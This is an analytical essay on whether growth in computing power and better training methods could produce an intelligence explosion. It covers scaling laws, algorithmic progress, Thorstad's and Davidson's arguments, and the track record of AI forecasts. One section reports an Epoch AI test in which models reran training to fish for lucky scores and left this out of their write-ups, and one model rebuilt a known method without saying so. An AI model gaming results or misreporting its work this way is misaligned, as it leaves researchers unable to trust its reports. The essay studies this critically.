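Neural networks offer a way to test the processing premise, because developers can compare the computing power used to train a model with what the model can do. So far, more computing power has improved results on nearly every ability that tests can measure. But better methods probably account for at least half of the improvement, and nobody can predict future improvements in methods from computer prices.

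### Training compute and better methods

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Our World in Data, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

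This growth is much faster than on Kurzweil's hardware curve. If a dollar bought twice as much computing power every year, that would account for a factor of only 2 out of the 4.3. Developers got the rest mainly by spending more on each model, and they can't keep doubling their spending every year.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less computing power. Researchers often multiply the computing power used by this gain in efficiency to get effective compute. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, using methods six times as efficient as last year's, the effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ operations, because the developer would have needed that many to get the same result with last year's methods.

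### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of ½ would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to the resources used in training. In its simplest form,

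L = aC^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and α are constants. If α is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Developers can use such a law to predict the loss of a large model from the results of much smaller ones.

Developers can't use a model's loss to predict which abilities it will have, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower its loss by getting better at spelling, geography or algebra. A small improvement in accuracy at each step can also make a big difference to a long task. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the proof only 12 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent accuracy at each step, it completes the proof 82 per cent of the time.

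Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is one of the strongest supporters of loss as a measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He expects lower loss to bring "further transformative capabilities" but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

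Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as science problems and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Loss doesn't measure the effect of this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

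Even the trend in loss can change abruptly. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that progress on measures of ability has not sped up as much, and that researchers don't agree on why. A forecaster who extrapolated either trend in 2025 would have learned little about the other.

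### How much came from each source

Individual tests are a poor guide to long-term progress because models soon get nearly everything right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They gave each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, and chose the values that best fitted the scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on that test.

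They then related a model's capability to its training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within each family differ in size but share the same data and training method, so differences in their capability should be due to compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

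e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for a little over half of that. Growth in compute explains the rest fairly well, since a 4.3-fold increase each year would add 0.168 × ln 4.3 ≈ 0.25 units.

At a sixfold reduction per year, developers would need 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times less compute after three years to reach the same capability, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 4.6 × 10²³. If they kept using 10²⁶ operations instead, they would gain about 0.9 units on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4o (1.77) and GPT-5 (2.65).

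However, the sixfold estimate is very uncertain, mostly because the three families give different values of k. With the LLaMA 2 models alone, the gain is about fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years. With the LLaMA 3.1 models, it is about twentyfold a year, or 8,000-fold in three years. Ho and colleagues give an overall range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Anthropic's account gives methods an even larger role. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter there points out that the largest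 Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

Three older Claude models show how much a developer can gain without improving pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. We can't attribute all of that gain to better methods, though, because reinforcement learning uses computing power too.

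Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is compatible with his claim about algorithmic progress, because researchers find better methods by trying them out, and every trial uses computing power. Dividing the credit between compute and methods therefore understates what compute contributed. The dependence of methods on compute also partly supports Moravec's view that good ideas follow fast machines, at least where researchers can test an idea by running it.

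Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may consist of finding and filtering better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of publicly available training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while changes to the models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

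### Gains that depend on scale

The sixfold estimate assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A technique called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

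Patel and Han's results are what we would expect if many gains were like this. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' sixfold. Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, but they also left out reinforcement learning and any methods companies had kept secret, so scale may not be the main reason for the difference.

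If gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress is partly a result of growth in compute, and methods would improve more slowly if companies stopped building larger machines. This matters little to a forecaster who expects both trends to continue, but a great deal to the idea of an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve their own methods faster than anyone can build new computers.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

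Good's argument requires a cycle in which better machines do better research, which leads to still better machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then keep improving fast enough to become far more intelligent than people.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish in the shallows are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. His best example is Moore's law. It held from 1971 to 2014, but companies had to put in about 18 times as much research effort to keep up the pace, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell by the same factor. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem,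 since the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them.

Chalmers assumed the opposite when he argued that more intelligent systems would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing wasn't vastly more capable than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, doesn't show what would happen in the hundredth round of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

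Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. In AI research, the part that cannot go faster might be building a chip factory or a power station.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement in performance.

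He warns against assuming that rapid growth will last. In 1960, when the world's population was growing faster and faster, one well-known model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population has continued to rise, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### When growth can outrun diminishing returns

Diminishing returns slow an intelligence explosion, but one may still happen if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper pointed out that standard economic models allow growth to accelerate even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can replace human workers in most tasks and some of the extra output goes into making more AI workers.

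Davidson uses a simple test based on this type of model. Let

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort).

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. If better methods double their efficiency, the same computers can do twice as much research. When r is greater than 1, the extra research more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer, and the explosion does not last.

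By this test, Thorstad's best example supports his opponents. Transistor counts that double every two years grow by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort over 43 years is growth of about 7 per cent a year. If we use transistor counts in place of algorithmic efficiency, r is therefore about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but transistor counts still grew far faster than research effort. Moore's law never became an explosion, because people did the research and, as Yudkowsky's example of Intel's engineers suggests, faster computers would not have sped them up much.

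We know much less about r for AI methods. If research effort triples every year, a sixfold yearly rise in efficiency gives an r of ln 6/ln 3 ≈ 1.6, which is enough for an explosion, while a doubling gives about 0.6, which is too low. Ho and colleagues' range easily includes both.

Gains that depend on scale make r look larger than it would be in an explosion, because companies have been increasing their training compute, while in Davidson's scenario the number of computers stays almost fixed. In his example, a company uses 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The second model is as good as one that would have taken 10²⁶ operations with the old methods, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But if they are only 2.5 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ operations, the right figure is 2.5. Davidson thinks the error is small because companies compare their methods every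 few months. In his example, though, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

Bottlenecks are less of an obstacle than Thorstad suggests. He says that even one would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but his calculation leaves room for a tenfold speed-up, and ten years' progress in one would be very disruptive. Researchers can also often replace a scarce resource with another. For example, another commenter suggests that researchers who are short of data might develop methods that need less of it or use more compute to generate it. This works only up to a point, since every replacement takes some time or money.

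The argument from linear improvement depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

Ho and colleagues' scale has the same property. They compared it with the length of tasks that models can do, measured by how long the tasks take people. A rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to this length doubling every four or five months. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and task length is a reasonable candidate.

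He is still right that returns diminish. In Ho and colleagues' equations, task length rises with training compute to the power of about 0.62, so ten times as much compute makes the tasks only about four times as long, which is less than the proportional growth Chalmers assumed. Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, but a forecaster who expects one has to show that r is above 1 and will stay there through many rounds of improvement, which nobody has done.

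### An attempt to invent a training method

An explosion of this kind also needs AI systems that can do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its own mistakes.

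The two models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the human paper. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that developers use for training, but no internet access. To try to beat a strong existing method, they had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. On a more generous reading it achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and the model seems to have copied the useful parts from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

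The models also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning better-scoring versions of the model saved during training, but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. Researchers who used such a system would have to check all its work, which would remove much of the saving.

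Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, so they no longer had to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. None of them fully matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles.

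This is good evidence that the models could not replace human researchers in October 2026, but it comes from a single task with a demanding target. Epoch AI chose a method that was already known to work, and most human research projects don't produce anything as good. To tell how far the models fall short of people, we would need to know how many human teams would succeed with the same instructions and 3,000 hours.

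AI can speed up research without inventing new methods, because much of the work is programming and running experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

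AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, yet these models failed to match a single recent paper on training. One likely reason is that a proof checker can tell definitively whether a proof is correct, while the score from a training run is noisy and can improve by luck.

### Speed and intelligence

Bringsjord's objection that speed is not intelligence is right about a fixed program, which computes the same things however fast it runs. But developers don't use extra power only to run the same program faster. In training, they use it to produce a different program. GPT-5 is not GPT-4 at a higher speed: it can solve problems that GPT-4 would get wrong however long it had to answer. Bringsjord's objection therefore misses the main way in which processing power has contributed to AI. (It would still hold for an ability that has no algorithm, since training could not find one.)

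Vinge replied instead that a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster would already be superhuman, in a sense he called "weak superhumanity". If it ran a million times as fast as a person, it would do a century's thinking in about 53 minutes. It would finish a proof that takes a mathematician seven years in less than four minutes, so people would find it hard to compete with.

Vinge agreed with Bringsjord that speed isn't everything. He distinguished weak superhumanity, which is a faster human mind, from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than that. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. His reply also assumes a machine already equivalent to a human mind, so it can't show that faster processors will produce one.

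A fast mind would also have to wait for the rest of the world. Epoch AI's 3,000 hours of experiments would take 30 hours on 100 processors, which would feel like about 3,400 years to a mind running at a million times human speed. It could plan other experiments meanwhile, but it would have to wait for those too. Its advantage would be greatest in work that needs little besides thought, such as pure mathematics.

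## Whether the forecasts are wishful

Greater computing power has helped make AI far more capable, but nobody has shown that it will lead to a singularity, so anyone who is sure of one believes more than the evidence shows. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors call this fideism, meaning belief held on faith, without proof or evidence. Other critics suspect that forecasters expect a singularity because they want one. Unlike the charge of fideism, which is about the quality of an argument, this is a claim about people, so testing it takes data on what forecasters have predicted and how often they were right.

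### Belief in the unseen

Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made their case in a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They begin with events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time. An event is weighty if rational people who knew it was coming would significantly change their beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can yet see. Their main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. They define the singularity as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They think it has the same three features, though they don't call it supernatural.

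They grade the reasons for believing in such events on a nine-point scale by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which runs from "certainly false" to "certain". A statement at the midpoint is "counterbalanced", so a rational person would not bet either way. The grades above the midpoint are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". It is certain that 1 = 1, but only evident that there is a cup on the desk in front of you, since you might be hallucinating.

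They then distinguish three views about when someone should believe in a weighty, unseen and distant event:

- Rationalism requires a logically valid argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- Empiricism requires direct perception of the event or being, perhaps with a valid argument built on it.
- Fideism permits belief with little or no evidence, which they take to mean that every argument for the event has at least one premise at or below the midpoint.

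The last definition rests on their "weakest-link principle", that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, so one doubtful premise makes a belief fideistic, however good the other premises are.

They apply this to Chalmers's three premises. They accept that his argument is valid, but say that the premise of human-level AI is neither beyond reasonable doubt, since people might be more powerful than Turing machines, nor evident, since nobody can see such AI coming. In a 2011 abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer that tries to converse.

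The premises might still be probable. The 2012 chapter argues against this by saying that AI effectively began with Aristotle's logic, over two thousand years ago, and still had no machine that could program as well as a mediocre beginner. It concedes that this "isn't much of an argument" and adds that anyone who thinks machines will probably become more intelligent than people must know what the extra intelligence would consist of. It reports a search of the literature that found no account of this. The chapter concludes that believers in the singularity are fideists, but says this "in no way implies" that the singularity won't happen, since people can believe true things on faith.

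### How much the standard rules out

No forecast can satisfy the empiricist standard by itself, because nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse has to combine observations with an argument, and can easily do so. Many longer-range forecasts can meet the rationalist standard in its weakest form. A forecaster can turn a trend into a valid argument by adding the premise that the trend will continue, and then only has to show that the premise is more likely true than not.

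Judging an argument by its weakest premise sometimes gives the wrong verdict, because the weakest premise is a poor measure of how well the argument supports its conclusion. Suppose an argument has three premises, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The argument passes because every premise is probable, but the chance that all three are true is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22 per cent.

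Suppose there are two independent routes to human-level AI, each with a 40 per cent chance of success. An argument from either route has a premise below the midpoint, so someone who relies on these two arguments counts as a fideist. But the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64 per cent, so she would no longer count as a fideist if she reworded her premise as "at least one of the two routes will succeed", even though her evidence would be the same.

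The word "fideist" also suggests something worse than the definition requires. In the 2011 abstract, a fideist believes without evidence, or even against it. By 2012, relying on one doubtful premise was enough to make someone a fideist. But a person with two strong premises and one doubtful one has a good deal of evidence, so calling her belief faith is misleading.

Many long-range forecasts assign a probability to an event rather than assert that it will happen. A geologist who gives a major earthquake a 30 per cent chance in the next 30 years doesn't believe that it will happen, but still has good reason to recommend stronger bridges. The charge of wishful thinking fits Kurzweil, who says what machines will do by 2029 and 2045, much better than Chalmers, who thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100.

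The evidence against human-level AI is also out of date. Bringsjord and his co-authors wrote that no machine could take a mathematical description of an arbitrary function on the whole numbers and write a program for it, even when the function was simple enough for a beginners' class. No machine could do this for every function, since some functions have no program, but language models now routinely solve the beginners' exercises. Toddlers no longer outperform them in conversation either. These successes support the first premise for anyone who treated the earlier failures as evidence against it in 2012.

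Someone can recognize greater intelligence without knowing what it consists of. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster knows that the grandmaster is better at chess, though she may have no idea what makes the grandmaster better.

### Scenarios and symptoms

Vinge replied, in a response that Eden and colleagues printed after the chapter, that pure rationalism is "not much use outside of mathematics". Scientists combine reasoning with experiments that can refute their ideas, but people who forecast technology can rarely run such experiments. He recommended that forecasters work out various scenarios and then watch for risks, symptoms and benchmarks. He had done this himself in 1993, when he also described how a singularity might fail to happen.

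He also named some symptoms of an approaching singularity. He expected machines to gradually take over more of what only people could do, and teams of people and computers to become ever more powerful. Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of such teamwork.

Vinge didn't mind if some of the people involved had a little faith. He thought that without it, entrepreneurs would fail less often, but the world would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. That is a defence of people who try to build something, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe their forecasts.

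Symptoms are useful only if they distinguish one scenario from another. Vinge expected more automation before a singularity, but automation would also increase if AI improved for another ten years and then stopped well short of superintelligence. Listing scenarios also doesn't show how likely each one is.

### Multiplying the steps

The physicist Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, offered a way to estimate the likelihood. He divided the forecast into three events:

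- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world until it is unrecognisable.

Since C requires B and B requires A, the probability of a singularity is

p(C) = p(A) × p(B if A) × p(C if B).

For each of these numbers, Nielsen proposed a range he thought a reasonable person could defend, and a narrower range for people with moderate views. He did not claim to know the numbers themselves.

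| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(B if A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C if B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| p(C) | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen avoided extreme probabilities because people are overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100 per cent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. He thought that anyone who put p(A) at 0.01 would need a deep insight into how human thought differs from computation, and that nobody had one. Anyone who put it at 0.99 would have to be sure that there were no unknown obstacles and that civilisation would not suffer a major collapse.

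Multiplying the probabilities of each step, as Nielsen does, is better than looking for the weakest link, because a doubtful step lowers the probability of the conclusion without making the whole belief a matter of faith. But the ranges are Nielsen's judgements, and his lower limits prevent the result from being negligible. If a reasonable person may never give a step a probability below 0.1, then any three-step story, however outlandish, has at least a one in a thousand chance of being true. Setting such a limit requires some positive reason to take each step seriously. There is one for human-level AI, since brains show that physical systems can be intelligent.

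The results of 2026 are a good reason to raise p(A), but they leave much more doubt about p(B if A), which depends on whether AI research can advance faster than its returns diminish. Someone who now puts p(A) at 0.95 and keeps Nielsen's moderate ranges for the other two steps could still put the chance of a Singularity anywhere from about 6 to 61 per cent.

### The Maes–Garreau law

If wishes guide the forecasts, the most obvious one is the wish not to die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed a law about this in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to upload their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk, she collected public predictions of when uploading would be possible and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks,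 the years matched in every case.

Maes didn't keep the data, so nobody can check this. Kelly later made his own chart of predictions and found that about half the forecasters expected the singularity before they died, but he assumed they would all live to 100. That gives a 40-year-old sixty years to be right, and many people would choose a date in that period even if they had no fear of death. Kelly nevertheless proposed a law that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope.

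Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested a stricter version of the claim that forecasts are wishful, in which forecasters expect human-level AI at about the time they would otherwise die. Their database held 257 predictions about AI since 1950, and 95 of these gave a date. For 55 of the dated predictions, they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) fell within five years either side of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, a ten-year window would have included about 17 per cent of them.

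AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test on a later version of the same data. If people predicted that AI would arrive just in time to save them from death, a 30-year-old would expect it in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

This is good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking about human-level AI, but it doesn't apply to forecasts of uploading, which Maes studied. AI Impacts points out that uploading or a singularity might save a person from death fairly directly, while human-level AI would not. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. The tests also can't detect wishes unrelated to age. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

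### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. A twenty-year forecast makes a researcher's work seem important, but nobody can prove it wrong until late in the researcher's career. To compare forecasts, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50 per cent year if the forecaster gave a year with that probability.

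Of 62 forecasts by people labelled "experts", 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Among the "non-experts", 13 of 33 (39 per cent) did so. Fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else.

That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction. The label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala confirmed the error in a post with the same title (2016) and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public. The error doesn't affect the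 test of the Maes–Garreau law, which used the forecasters' ages.

Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecasters' field and did find differences. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54 per cent of forecasts put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. The general AI researchers' optimism may be wishful, but another possible explanation is that people who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

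Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason to distrust all these dates. Experts predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out. They also argued that people can predict when hard work will finish a project much more accurately than when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long that a proof seemed unlikely to come soon. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later, so insights can also arrive much earlier than people expect.

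### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made enough predictions with specific dates that other people can check his record. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Bill Gates once ranked Kurzweil above everyone else as a forecaster of AI. Kurzweil also rates himself highly. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives his assessment of 108 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 89 as "entirely correct" and 13 as "essentially correct". In a larger set of 147, he counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct.

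Armstrong organised an independent assessment of the 1999 book and reported it in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers marked them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, was much harsher. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers marked 105 statements on the same scale, and 34 volunteers returned their answers. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Luu marked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia that a magazine article had cited as proof of Kurzweil's accuracy.

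| Assessor | Predictions | Counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
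| Luu | Wikipedia's list | Luu's own judgement | 7% |

Part of the difference comes from how assessors divide up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers treated this as two statements. One volunteer judged the first false and the second true, but the second was hardly a prediction. Several predictions can also depend on the same technology, so if Kurzweil was wrong about that technology, they would all be wrong.

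We can also tell little about skill from the percentages unless we know how bold the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent in Luu's comparison, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against bad ones. Kurzweil's predictions were often specific and surprising for their time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged them surprisingly good but thought his self-assessment was very inaccurate.

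The gap between Kurzweil's marks for himself and those from independent assessors is better evidence of bias than the forecasters' ages. The assessors may have been too strict or unaware of some new products, but all of them gave him less than half the marks he gave himself. Luu thinks he also rounds figures in the direction he hopes for. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year", when the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that people could in effect outrun death. By 2016 he expected this in 2029, so his predicted date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years.

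Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, by contrast, has stayed at 2029 since 1999. One commenter on Armstrong's assessment said that Kurzweil's errors were mostly about hardware and biology, and that he did much better on software. Speech recognition, for example, arrived later than he had predicted but much as he had described it. This fits poorly with the usual account of his method, which treats the hardware trend as solid evidence and the software predictions as hopeful.

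### What recent forecasts rest on

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have evidence that Kurzweil lacked in 1999, because they can measure both how fast computers run and what AI systems do. Ho and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks the best models can do doubles every four or five months.

Suppose a model can do tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 250 times as long, or about eight doublings. If each doubling takes four and a half months, models will be able to do a year's work in three years. If each takes seven months, they will be able to do it in nearly five. As in Kurzweil's calculation, the forecaster has to decide what level counts as human, but choosing a task ten times as long would add only about fifteen months at the faster rate.

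The main problem with this calculation is that developers test models on tasks that are easy to mark. Unlike a long programming exercise, a year of research consists largely of deciding what is worth doing and recognising when an idea has failed. Models did badly at this when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. A forecaster who extends the curve from short tasks with clear answers to all intellectual work is assuming that the remaining abilities will improve in the same way.

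Surveys of experts are another source of forecast dates. In 2016 Katja Grace asked leading AI scientists when machines would be able to do many tasks, such as folding laundry and writing school essays, and 352 replied. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody predicted the AI revolution except these experts. Critics can at least check their answers, which were recorded before language models became famous.

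In a later survey, in 2023, the experts' middle estimate was 2047 for human-level AI but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forum comment, *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, calls this 69-year gap strange. Some delay would make sense if people expected laws or customs to keep humans in their jobs, but the question was about what machines could do. Since a job is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task should soon be able to do every job. The experts probably don't have a settled opinion if a change of wording can move the date by 69 years. They also answered before AI had proved any famous conjecture.

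The same comment objects to counting the forecasting site Metaculus as a source of expert opinion, because anyone can take part. Metaculus users can change their forecasts as news arrives, which is an advantage over a survey, but many don't.

A third group of forecasts comes from explicit models of how AI research might speed up. Armstrong and colleagues think models are generally more reliable than experts' unaided judgement, and critics can at least see which assumption produces a model's result. For example, Davidson's test for an intelligence explosion depends on whether the ratio r stays above 1.

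Small errors in r matter a great deal. Take a simple version of the model in which doubling the research effort would double the rate of progress if ideas didn't get harder to find. After ten doublings of efficiency, progress is about three times as fast as at the start if r is 1.2, but less than half as fast if r is 0.9. The available estimates of algorithmic progress are much too uncertain to show which value is closer, so a precise date from such a model would depend more on the modeller's choice of r than on the data.

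### Motives on both sides

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. He adds that people in Japan commonly take a different approach. He may be right about why the belief appeals to so many people in the West, but its appeal doesn't show that it is false, since people can want something to happen and still expect it because of evidence.

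Forecasters don't all want the singularity to come soon. Sam Altman, who says it is already under way, runs a company that sells AI and may therefore want this to be true. Others expect powerful AI soon but dread it, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for their forecasts.

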